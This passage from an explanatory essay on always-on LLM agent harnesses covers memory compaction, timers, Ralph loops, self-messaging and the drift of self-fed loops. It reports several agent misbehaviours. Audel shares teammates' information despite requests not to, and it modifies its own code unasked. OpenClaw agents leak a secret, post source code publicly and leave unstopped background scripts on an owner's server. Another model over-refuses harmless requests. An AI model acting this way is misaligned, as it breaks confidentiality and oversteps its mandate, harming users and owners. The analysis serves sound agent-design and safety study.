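When *U* is much larger than *N*, this is nearly as long as the list itself. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that can search the raw record, because searching is like Bob going back to Alice with his question.

An agent that can search its record still has to realize that it should. Suppose Ana told Audel at step 900 that a client's name was confidential until March. In the illustration, the summary of that period has fewer than two tokens per step, so it might contain only "helped Ana with a client presentation". When Ben asks for a list of current clients, Audel could find the client's name and include it, because nothing in its context would prompt it to search for restrictions.

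*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this memory blindness, where an agent doesn't know that its storage contains a critical fact. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) notes that an agent can't detect such errors from the compacted context alone. This also limits systems that try to check the original only when necessary. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) describes one that answers from summaries and opens the linked raw log when it detects that a summary is insufficient, but a summary that leaves out Ana's condition can look sufficient.

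A harness could instead search for related memories without waiting for the model to ask. In August 2026, Audel built a background process to do this for every new thought. At first the process didn't work, because its code tried to read the thought from an environment variable that nothing had set. It ran on every thought and returned nothing, which looked the same as finding no relevant memories. Audel found the fault later that night, when it checked whether the process was properly connected.

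### The model as its own memory manager

*MemGPT* (2023) had already given a model tools to manage its own memory. The idea comes from operating systems, which move data between main memory and disk so that programs seem to have more memory than the machine does. MemGPT's context has three parts: fixed instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit through function calls, and a queue of recent messages. Everything else, including a searchable database of all past messages, stays outside the context, and the model has to call a function to retrieve any of it.

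In MemGPT, much depends on what the model chooses to record and retrieve. Headlong gives the model an overview of its whole history without requiring these choices, but the overview of the oldest period has only 1.6 tokens per step, so it can refer to little of what happened then.

Laude began its early experiments in 2023 and credits MemGPT with exploring, in parallel, how an agent might receive messages while it is busy. The older Headlong project, which Laude cites as the source of the name, stored thoughts in a shared database table, and people could curate them into datasets.

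### One stream, many people

Everyone on Laude's team talks to the same Audel, and what each person says can influence its replies to all the others. Audel often brings up things it was discussing with someone else. It once reviewed two teammates' unfinished code without being asked and caught a model name that one of them had hardcoded. An ordinary agent with access to the code could have found that too. But an agent with a separate session for each person couldn't tell Ben that Ana had solved his problem last week, unless something passed that information between sessions.

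Audel also often tells people what it has been working on with someone else if they ask, even though the team has asked it not to. Laude reports this as the builders' impression rather than a measurement, and advises people to assume that anything they tell the agent reaches everyone who talks to it.

A request for secrecy is text in the stream like any other. To follow it, the model has to work out in every reply who is asking, who supplied each piece of information, and who else may hear it. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) distinguishes keeping users' identities separate from limiting the use of information that didn't come up in the shared conversation. Audel can apparently tell its teammates apart, since it can report what it did with a particular person, but it has trouble withholding information.

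Other agents have the same weakness. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes it partly to training, which mostly involves one user at a time. It cites tests in which models summarizing meetings leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, despite explicit privacy instructions. Separate channels alone don't solve the problem either. One of the OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied promised to answer only by email, but revealed on a public Discord channel that there was a secret.

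Memory makes agents more useful but also gives them more information to leak. In a test with several agents and users, *PiSAs* (2026) found that a mix of private and shared memory raised the completeness of the agents' work by 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points. But visibility violations, roughly cases where someone could access information they shouldn't have, rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%. A single stream for a whole team shares more than that setup because it has no private part.

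### Filtering before the model reads

Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, proposes to keep secrets out of the model's input altogether. (This is Sibo Liu, not the Liu who tested competing statements.) The harness labels each memory with the people who were present when it was recorded. It adds the memory to a new context only if everyone who will see the reply was among them. If *V*(*C*) is the set of current viewers and Aud(*m*) the original audience of memory *m*, the condition is

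*V*(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*m*)

Suppose Ana tells the agent privately that she is leaving in March. The audience for that memory is Ana and the agent's owner. If Ana later asks about it in any private channel, the agent can use the memory. When Ana and Ben are both in the conversation, the harness leaves the memory out because Ben wasn't there when she shared it. If the harness can't determine who is present, it uses only public information.

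Liu argues that filtering the reply instead would be too late, because the model would already have read the secret. In an agent like Audel, the model might also have acted on it before writing any reply. Liu's system kept every forbidden fact out of the context in 79 synthetic scenarios. That result mostly tests the code, because the rule excludes such facts by construction.

Summaries are harder. When a summary combines facts from several audiences, Liu's system can't check them one by one, so it withholds the whole summary from everyone but the owner. Headlong's older tiers would run into this problem constantly, because a summary of 2,048 steps may include conversations with the entire team. To apply the rule, Headlong would have to filter and then summarize the trajectory separately for each group of people who talk to the agent together. It could still keep a single record, since the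 context is only a view of it.

The agent's own thoughts would need labels too. If Audel thought about Ana's departure while nobody was talking to it, that thought would need the same restriction as her message, and so would every later thought based on it. The filter would also have to cover searches of the trajectory files, or a script could retrieve the restricted information. The more strictly Headlong separated people's information, the fewer connections Audel could make between their work.

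Laude hasn't studied what happens when two people give Audel conflicting instructions. Suppose Ana asks it to keep an old branch of the code, and a month later Ben tells it to delete every branch untouched for three weeks. Ben's request is in the context word for word, while Ana's may have shrunk to a few tokens or disappeared from the summary. Tiered compaction would probably favor Ben because he spoke last. Shapira and colleagues' agents also tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, recently or coercively. A harness could keep standing requests such as Ana's in full, however old they are, but the team would still have to decide whose request takes priority.

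## What starts the next thought

Audel's thought stream continues only when the harness calls the model again, however much its trajectory already contains. Even an agent that seems to think on its own needs something to trigger each call.

*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) distinguishes the agent loop from a second loop in the harness around it. If the harness treats the task as unfinished after the model answers, it can add a message to the same session, start a new session, or send the task to another machine. Some programmers now work mostly on this outer loop. Ronacher quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code: "I don't prompt Claude anymore. I have loops running that prompt Claude".

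A run here means one pass through the agent loop, from the trigger until the model stops calling tools. Agents fall into five groups by what triggers the next run.

| What triggers the next run | What carries over | Who decides to continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person's message | The conversation, in full or compacted | The person |
| A timer | The conversation, or only a checklist | Whoever set the schedule |
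| An outer loop that restarts the same prompt | Files, but no conversation | Nobody; the loop repeats until someone stops it |
| A message the agent left for itself | The whole session, plus the message | The model, up to a limit |
| The end of the previous run, every time | The trajectory, as the harness renders it | The harness; the model chooses only what to think or do |

Many agents combine several of these triggers. Codex normally waits for a person's message, but other outside events can also start a run. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*, ChatGPT can run a saved task in response to an event, such as updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email. The email's sender then triggers the run, and may be a stranger to the person who set up the task.

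### Timers

OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue connected to her inbox, also runs on a timer. According to its documentation, a "heartbeat" starts a run every 30 minutes by default. The harness sends the model a fixed prompt with instructions to read a checklist in a file, follow it strictly, and not infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, which the harness discards. If the checklist is empty, the harness skips the call to save money. But if the file doesn't exist, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

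The person can also tell the agent to update the checklist when it is out of date. The agent then chooses some of its own future work, but the timer still determines when it does that work.

A heartbeat normally runs in the agent's main session, so the model receives the whole conversation, which OpenClaw puts at around 100,000 tokens. At 48 heartbeats a day, the input totals 4.8 million tokens. Tirmazi and colleagues list a price of $10 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5, so an agent with nothing to do would cost $48 a day before any discount for caching. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh session cuts the input to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens per heartbeat, and the cost to between about $1 and $2.40 a day, but the model no longer receives the conversation.

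Hermes has separate features for prompting an agent in its current conversation and in a new session. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a recurring instruction inside the current conversation, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes and reporting meaningful changes. The heartbeat never interrupts a run, and a person's message always goes first. If the agent was busy through several intervals, it gets one prompt rather than a backlog. Jobs that don't need the conversation can use cron, a scheduler that starts each one in a new session.

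The Hermes prompt also tells the model to reply briefly and stop if nothing has changed, so that an idle check doesn't create busywork. OpenClaw's warning about old tasks seems to serve a similar purpose. A model will usually try to act on a prompt, and a timer keeps sending prompts even when there is nothing to do.

Both agents receive the prompt as a user message, although no person has just written one. Hermes does label it as a recurring instruction.

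### The Ralph loop

In mid-2025 Geoffrey Huntley popularized a much cruder outer loop, named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives it as one line of Bash:

```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

A Ralph loop sends the contents of PROMPT.md to a coding agent, waits for the agent to finish, and sends the same text again, forever. Each round starts with an empty context, and the progress from earlier rounds is in the files. In Konwinski's Fibonacci loop, by contrast, the prompt changed each time and held everything the next step needed.

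Huntley used the method to build a programming language called CURSED. He prompted the agent to read the specifications and a plan file, choose the most important unfinished item, and implement only that. The agent then updated the plan for the next round. Huntley also had it write down why each test mattered, because in later rounds it wouldn't have that reasoning in its context and might delete a test that looked pointless.

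The model chooses the next item but doesn't control whether there is another round. A person still guides much of the work. Huntley watched the output for recurring problems, adjusted the prompt, and often threw away the plan and ran the loop with a different prompt to write a new plan. The model reads the same specifications in every round, so a mistake in them affects every round. Huntley noticed only after a month that one specification defined the same keyword twice, for two opposing purposes.

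Starting over each time is wasteful because the agent has to read the specifications again, but it keeps the context from filling with old attempts. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) argues that the whole point of the method is to split the work into pieces with independent contexts, which matters more than running forever, and that Anthropic's official Ralph plugin missed this. The plugin, released in December 2025, uses a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs when the model finishes and that can make the model continue. Anthropic uses the name more loosely, for hooks or scripts that keep an agent iterating.

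The Ralph loop can't detect when the work is done. Dex once spent an hour preparing a document of coding standards, half of it with an engineer on the team, and then started a loop with the instruction to make the code match them. After six hours the agent reported that it had finished, so Dex stopped the loop. Other changes to the code soon conflicted with the result, and the team never merged it. They now use a timer instead of a continuous loop to run such a prompt once a night, and they merge one small change each morning.

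A harness can also check after each round whether to continue. Ronacher notes that many successful loops use another model as the judge, and that the judge's signal only has to be good enough to drive another round, even if it isn't objective.

### A message to itself

Alberduris wrote a Claude Code plugin, in about fifty lines of code, so that an agent could pause, note what to try next, and continue in the same session.

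1. A skill tells the agent that it can send itself a message.
2. The agent calls a small script with the text of the message, and the script saves it in a temporary file.
3. The agent finishes its turn with an ordinary reply and no further tool calls.
4. A stop hook looks for the file. If it finds one, it blocks the stop and gives the text to the model as new input.
5. If there is no file, the agent stops and waits for the person.

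Here the model does decide whether to continue, because the session goes on only if the model has left itself a message. A person can influence that decision through the agent's standing instructions, and Alberduris suggests adding a line that encourages self-messages on complex tasks. By default, the plugin allows 200 self-messages in a row. Alberduris estimates that this is 8 to 12 hours of work, or one message every two and a half to three and a half minutes.

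It isn't obvious why the agent should finish before prompting itself. It could write "now try the other approach" in the middle of its work and carry on. Either way, the harness makes another model call on the full history, as Alberduris acknowledges.

The histories end differently, though. After a tool call, the model's last output is a request, the stop reason is `tool_use`, and the next input is the tool's result. After a finished turn, the last output is a closing reply, the stop reason is `end_turn`, and the next input normally comes from a person.

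The rest of the explanation is Alberduris's conjecture that training has taught the model to continue its current line of work after a tool result and to treat a finished turn as concluded. If so, a message that arrives after a finished turn should prompt the model to take a fresh look at the problem, whereas the same words in the middle of a turn would lead it to continue what it was doing. This is plausible, since a model's output depends on everything before it, including the kind of message that came last. But Alberduris gives no measurement of the effect's size.

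Claude Code delivers the self-message as feedback from a hook, not as a user message, so the model may give it less weight. Alberduris suspects that it does, but calls this an open question. A fairly simple experiment would give the agent the same text as a tool result, as hook feedback and as a user message, and compare how often the agent changes its approach and how often the change helps.

Self-messages keep everything in one session, so each one adds to the context, which is the opposite of a Ralph loop's problem. Alberduris found that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned noticeably worse beyond about 100,000 tokens. Alberduris describes the plugin as more of a toy than a useful tool, partly because errors can build up when nobody corrects them.

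### One wake-up in Headlong

A Headlong agent doesn't have to leave itself a message to continue, because every run ends by scheduling another. Laude describes one wake-up roughly as follows:

1. A new entry in the trajectory wakes the loop. It could be a message from Ana or the wake-up that the previous run scheduled.
2. The `context` program renders the trajectory into a list of messages, using tiered compaction. The prompt asks the model to choose the next thought given its past thoughts.
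3. The model replies with some reasoning, a Bash script, or both.
4. If there is a script, Bash runs it, and `shellm` goes back to step 3 with the output, as in any of its runs.
5. The run ends and schedules the next wake-up. When the wait is over, the wake-up goes into the trajectory as a new entry, which takes the process back to step 1.

If Ana writes during the wait, her message wakes the loop immediately. Her message and the agent's own wake-up enter the loop the same way, so Headlong doesn't need separate sessions for conversations and for its own projects.

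Laude contrasts *Headlong* with "reactive" harnesses, but its parts are reactive too. Its README describes the agent's mind as a set of reactive thought processes that a dispatcher runs. These processes respond to new entries, and the agent always has new entries because each run leads to another.

The design is also closer to a heartbeat than Laude's phrase "never asleep" suggests, because no model runs during the wait. Someone could get something similar by setting a short timer in an OpenClaw agent's main session and replacing the prompt with a request for the next thought. The default prompts would still produce very different agents, because OpenClaw's includes a warning against picking up old tasks from earlier chats, while Headlong's includes an instruction to build on whatever the model was thinking about before.

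### What idle thinking costs

Running an agent continuously costs money, so Headlong thinks less often when nobody is talking to it. It waits 5 seconds before the next thought, then 10, then 20, and keeps doubling the wait up to a configurable cap. A new message resets the wait to zero.

Laude doesn't give the cap, but suppose it is 320 seconds. The wait before the *n*th idle thought is then

*w*ₙ = min(5 × 2ⁿ⁻¹, 320) seconds

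The first seven waits are 5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 seconds, which add up to 635 seconds. The remaining 2,965 seconds of the hour have room for nine more waits of 320 seconds, which makes 16 thoughts in the first hour, ignoring the time the thoughts take. A constant 5-second wait would allow 720.

After the first hour, the agent settles at about 11 thoughts an hour, so it has around 275 in its first idle day. Without a cap on the waits between thoughts, they would keep doubling and the agent would have only 14 thoughts that day. The cap determines how much an idle agent costs and how much it can get done more than the starting rate does.

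Laude's figure of $1 to $2 an hour for Audel's background thinking is for models such as Z.ai's GLM or xAI's Grok. That is $24 to $48 a day, or $720 to $1,440 over 30 days. If Audel's cap were 320 seconds, each idle thought would cost about 9 to 18 cents, and an agent that kept thinking every 5 seconds at that price would cost $64 to $128 an hour.

The backoff limits only how often runs start, so a single run can still involve a long series of scripts and model calls if the agent finds something to work on.

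### Forty-eight minutes on August 5

On August 5, 2026, Audel built the recall process that was supposed to bring related memories into its thought stream. It tested the process by calling it directly, and the test worked. Late that night, when nobody was talking to it, Audel went back to check whether the process was connected to the rest of its code.

The harness sent each new thought through a pipe, which passes one program's output to another, but the recall code read from an unset environment variable instead.

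Audel suspected the missing variable. Before changing any code, it searched its whole codebase to confirm that nothing set the variable, and checked its other background processes for the same mistake. Only the recall process had it. Audel then rewrote the code to read from the pipe, as the working processes did. The first edit failed without an error message, but Audel noticed, applied it again, and tested the whole path until memories appeared in its thoughts.

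The work took 48 minutes. According to Laude, nobody directed it or gave permission for it, and the team later added the repaired process to the main version of Headlong. Audel's first, direct test showed that the part worked but not that anything used it. Human programmers often make the same mistake, and Audel did well to go back and check the connection.

Laude selected this episode and published only 15 of the 343 log lines from that period, so it shows what Audel can do but not how often. An agent can also do a lot between waits. The log averages about one line every eight seconds, whereas an idle agent on the schedule above would have woken about 14 times in the same 48 minutes. Not every line is a model call, and Laude's settings may differ from the example, but an agent busy with its own project clearly doesn't get the cost savings of idling.

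In the same project, Audel accidentally stopped its own service while trying to deploy the recall process. A loop in which each run schedules the next can't restart itself once it stops, and nothing outside the loop restarted Audel.

### Is "self-directed" the right word?

Laude calls Headlong's loop "self-guided". Whether the August repair was self-directed depends on which part of the direction is meant.

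People wrote both the loop and the prompt, and Audel was following the prompt's instruction each time it produced a next thought. A person gives each Headlong agent a name and a personality, and the installer conducts an interview and creates the agent's first thoughts. Audel's trajectory was also full of messages from a team that builds software, including the software Audel runs on. Laude has adjusted over time how eagerly Audel pursues its own projects and how much of itself it may modify. An agent like this that checks its own code at night is doing roughly what its builders set it up to do.

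But by Laude's account, no person chose this task, decided when to do it, or suggested where the fault might be. The same was true on Audel's first day, when it sent a teammate an unrequested audit of eight old code branches and wrote again ten minutes later to correct its count. A checklist could have prompted a nightly test of the recall process only if someone had already thought of testing it.

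"Self-triggered" is accurate for the loop, and "self-directed" is fair for the choice of task within it. We call some employees self-directed even though their upbringing and job description come from other people. Using the word for Audel is similarly reasonable, as long as it doesn't suggest that Audel's interests arose independently of its prompt and history, or that the people who wrote the prompt have no responsibility for what follows.

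*Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) defines reactive agents differently. It calls most existing agents reactive because people configure them by hand and the configuration then stays fixed. By that standard, a Ralph loop with an unchanging prompt is reactive even though it never waits for anyone, while Audel is not, because it can rewrite its own code. The distinction is useful, but it concerns what an agent can change about itself, and an agent that can change itself could still run only when a person writes to it.

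Someone could use Headlong to test how much the background matters by forking Audel's trajectory from just before the check, giving the copies different personalities or removing the team's messages about code, and counting how many still look for the fault. If nearly all of them did, the persona and the messages would explain little, and the model's training would be a more likely source of the behavior. If only the original did, most of the direction would have come from the persona and messages that people had supplied. We can't tell which is true from the 15 published log lines, because they all come from the repair itself.

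### Dots and Muse

By late 2026, large companies were selling agents that act between conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, from September, describes dots, the company's personal agents, as "always-on". That term could apply to an agent that runs on a timer, one that responds to outside events, or one whose runs always trigger the next.

In OpenAI's more specific descriptions, a dot's next thought seems to start mainly from a person's goal combined with timers. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, the person gives the dot a goal, and the dot can keep making progress between conversations until the person pauses it. Citing the help pages, Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks, but are limited to read-only actions when they act unasked.

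OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, from December 2, gives an example. Without a new message from the user, a dot notices that a television they bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the store's price-match policy. It starts a refund request only after the user approves. The dot's thinking and acting therefore have different triggers, whereas Audel's scripts run as soon as the model writes them.

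It is less clear what starts the next thought in Meta's agent, Muse. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that it proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas, so it doesn't only wait for messages. Meta also describes it as learning from conversations and reflecting on what matters to the person. That reflection could happen on a timer, after each conversation, or in a continuous loop.

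Cost makes a continuous loop at Audel's pace unlikely for either product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that only the more expensive Pro plan had dots at first because they take a lot of computing power and a limited release would show how people use them. OpenAI says efficiency improvements allowed it to expand dots to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. That would pay for 10 to 20 hours of Audel's background thinking, at $1 to $2 an hour.

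## What self-fed loops do over time

An agent like Audel, which wakes itself hundreds of times a day, soon works mostly from text it wrote itself. An early mistake or interest can affect every later step.

### How errors add up

The pessimistic argument about long loops is that the chance of an error-free run shrinks with each step. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps are right with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

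Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to get the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with a success rate of *s*:

*H* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*

For a 50% chance of success, *H* is 69 steps when *p* is 0.99 and 693 steps when *p* is 0.999. Raising *p* by less than one percentage point, which makes little difference on short tasks, makes the longest feasible task ten times as long.

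The formula assumes a single error ruins the task. But an agent can often check a step and repair it, as Audel did when one of its edits to the recall process failed silently. Suppose a check after each step catches and fixes nine errors out of ten. An agent that gets 99% of steps right then has an effective error rate of 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. The check works best when it uses something outside the model's own text, such as a test or the original file. Sinha and colleagues found that prompting a model to verify its own answers helped only partly.

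### Copying its own mistakes

The formula is also too optimistic in assuming that *p* stays constant. A language model is trained to produce likely continuations of text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

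Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns. When the record contained only correct answers, the largest models were nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers it contained, the worse they did. The record was equally long in both cases, so length can't explain the difference. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too.

Models that reason before they answer did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 was equally accurate at turn 100 whether its earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result rather than a likely continuation, or that it may have helped that the reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. If leaving out old reasoning does help, a Headlong agent has less protection, because its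 trajectory keeps its old thoughts.

The test also scored each addition separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got full marks. Reasoning can therefore prevent new mistakes without correcting an old one.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, shows that an error in a model's history can persist through later steps. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, processed 400 records one after another and numbered each one. It never miscounted in 20 runs on each of two machines, 16,000 steps in all. Serval then changed one number in the model's history, at around step 100, to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and was still ten too high about 20 steps later.

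When the harness put the correct count before every new message, the model recovered within two steps in all 20 runs. This reminder was ideal because it came from a program that always had the correct count. Adding irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in every run. So did adding a list of the records the model had already seen, which was meant to help it spot repeats.

Some of the model's errors also became more common without any interference. After step 200, its error rate at recognizing repeated records was about six times as high, partly because it began mistaking new records for old ones. Qwen3-8B is small and old, so a current model would probably last longer. But an agent that takes its count of finished emails from its own last summary has the same weakness, and a harness can avoid it by counting the emails in the mailbox.

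### Eighteen runs without a task

An agent without a task can't give a wrong answer the way it can when counting, but its output can still drift or repeat itself. Szeider ran six models without a task in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), with three runs of ten cycles for each.

In each cycle, the model could save and look up memories and send messages to a human operator, who wrote only in reply. It ended each cycle with a private note to itself, which the harness fed into the next cycle through a template for reflection and planning. Under the system prompt, the model had no external task and could do what it wanted.

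Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In systematic production, the agent gave itself a project and worked on it like an engineer. In methodological self-inquiry, it ran experiments on its own behavior. In recursive conceptualization, it developed a philosophy of its own nature.

| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
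| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In one run, o3 started with ant colonies, which find short routes by following scent trails. It designed an algorithm that adds a repellent scent, worked out when the algorithm would be stable, and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the code, but it found four bugs by stepping through it in text.

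Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle with a message to the operator. Instead, it began by rereading its notes about itself. For the next test, it made the safer prediction that it would start with some kind of internal reflection.

One run of Claude Opus 4.1 went from the Ship of Theseus (the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after someone has replaced every plank) to theories of consciousness. Near the end, it asked the operator about the "win condition" of their exchange. The operator replied that the game wasn't infinite, "since I'm mortal", and the agent concluded that finitude creates meaning.

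The operator clearly influenced that run and may have influenced others. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged five to eight messages to the operator per run, and all nine of their runs were about themselves. The other three models averaged 0.7 to 2.3 messages, and seven of their nine runs were projects. Writing about themselves may lead models to send a person more questions, or the operator's replies may have encouraged that writing.

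With only three runs per model, a model that chose projects half the time would still choose them in all three runs one time in eight. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token, at or near zero for all six models, so the three runs may have been partly repeats. Szeider acknowledges that ten cycles may be too few to show how behavior develops later. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session, but the agents had few tools and little time.

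In another test in the study, Szeider had each of the six models continue every finished run and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Grok 4 gave itself 1.0 when it continued its own runs, and 9.3 on average when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. Because only the history differed, the ratings are good evidence that a model's account of itself can depend on the text it continues, and poor evidence about experience.

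All six models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with newer ones. A similar experiment from October 2025, *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, let an agent choose its own tasks over many runs. The agent chose textbook exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and several programs that check for perfect squares. It sometimes repeated a task because it hadn't recorded finishing it. The choice of exercises probably comes from training, but the repetition is a fault in the loop that better records can fix.

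### Talking to a copy

Newer evidence comes from a closely related setup, in which two copies of one model talk to each other. Each copy treats the other's messages as someone else's, although the same model wrote all of them.

The best-known result is in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a developer's report on a model and its tests). The Memo's *Special edition* (2025) quotes the card's finding that Claude "gravitated to profuse gratitude and increasingly abstract and joyous spiritual or meditative expressions". Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state the conversations keep ending up in. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Bowman and Fish of Anthropic, opens with a sample that begins "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

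*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports that more than 90% of the conversations between two copies of a model moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude to near-wordless symbols. One explanation it cites is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, and the small increases add up.

But the conversations lasted that long only because the harness kept them going. Anthropic reports in the same system card that when Claude could end a conversation with itself, it did so at turn 7 on average.

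Later Claude models often return to other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a page in an independent wiki on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven models. The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (about 50%), and "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (about 46%). *Section 5* of the wiki reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed less spiritual behavior than earlier models, but *Section 7* reports that 55% of its conversations ended in circular talk about being unable to end.

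Models from other companies do this too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages, starting from "Hello!" and an open-ended prompt. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached the spiritual phase in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also assigned the phases, using a predefined scale that ended in spiritual bliss, so the test could have missed other states that conversations might settle into.

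Ko and Geiping's own experiment allowed for other endpoints. They had two copies of each model debate 20 controversial topics, and converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. The debates started out similar across models, but diverged until each model's final messages formed their own cluster. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with new random seeds. So self-conversations do seem to settle, but the endpoint depends on the model and doesn't have to be spiritual.

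A fixed theme isn't necessarily harmful. Most of the models that Lopez-Sola and colleagues tested gave safe answers to dangerous questions more often after talking to a copy of themselves. The spiritual content may contribute little to this effect, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. Grok 4.3, however, refused about six times as many harmless requests as before.

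### The loop or the prompt?

In all these experiments, someone wrote a prompt telling the model to continue, and that prompt may have caused some of what followed. Szeider's prompt tells the model that it exists in cycles, has a persistent memory and must "proactively choose what to explore". These instructions point an agent with few tools except its own memory toward questions about memory and identity.

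The timing helps separate the two causes. Claude Opus 4.1 opened one of Szeider's runs by remarking that it was both the experiment and the experimenter. This was in the first cycle, before the loop had fed anything back, so the theme must have come from the prompt and the model's training. Similarly, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) got models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to claim experiences through straightforward prompting.

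The loop can still strengthen what the prompt starts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a worldview survey, once after the opening prompt alone and once after the full conversation. The full conversation changed more answers than the opening prompt alone. Serval's experiment shows the loop's effect most clearly, because the instructions stayed the same and only one number in the history changed.

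A loop also doesn't make an agent pursue its own projects. The OpenClaw agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had heartbeats and scheduled jobs and could have left themselves to-do lists for later runs. They almost never did, and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduler may have contributed, but the agents behaved the same way after an update fixed some of those faults. Audel does start its own projects, probably in part because Headlong prompts it for its next thought.

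Prompts can also include files that the agent edits. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) examined posts by OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found the Ship of Theseus there too, as a model for how an agent continues from one session to the next. These agents load files named SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md each time they start, so it isn't surprising that they write about identity.

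An experiment could separate the two causes by running one model with either Szeider's prompt or a bare "continue", and with either its own history or a blank context in each cycle. A theme that appears even with a blank context can't come from the loop, but one that grows only when the model can read its earlier notes probably does.

### Four attempts to start an endless loop

Shapira and colleagues also tried to trap agents in loops. They got the idea from a false alarm, when two agents seemed unable to stop replying to each other and the owner took one of them, Flux, offline. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages.

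1. A researcher asked an agent named Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes with longer and longer gaps between checks, and stopped.
2. The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would cause a change. Ash avoided the trap by handing the job to two background scripts, but neither script had a condition for stopping. When the researcher asked about doing the same for ten files, Ash listed the problems, including wasted resources, and left the two scripts running.
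3. Ash contacted Flux on Discord to compare projects. Flux received its own messages back with its user ID on them and took them for messages from a second copy of itself. It began to post its own source code in public, to compare it with the supposed copy's. Ash correctly identified the mistake but didn't step in. After about six minutes, Flux worked it out and ended the conversation.
4. The researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, always with a follow-up question. They kept this up for at least nine days.

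The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which is less than OpenClaw's estimate for a single heartbeat in a long session. The scripts from the second attempt were arguably worse, because a small request had left permanent processes on the owner's server. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

During those nine days, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and saved it as a skill. Nobody had asked for one. The instruction to keep replying had created the loop, and its theme came from the researcher's opening question, which was about how agents coordinate.

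Flux's confusion was a fault of the loop itself, because Flux mistook its own output for someone else's. A harness could prevent this by filtering out the agent's own messages. Flux recovered without help, a possibility that the simple formula for compounding errors leaves out.

### Ideas that copy themselves into memory

An idea can also pass from one agent's loop into another's. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its title for ideas or goals that lead an agent to pass them on to other agents.

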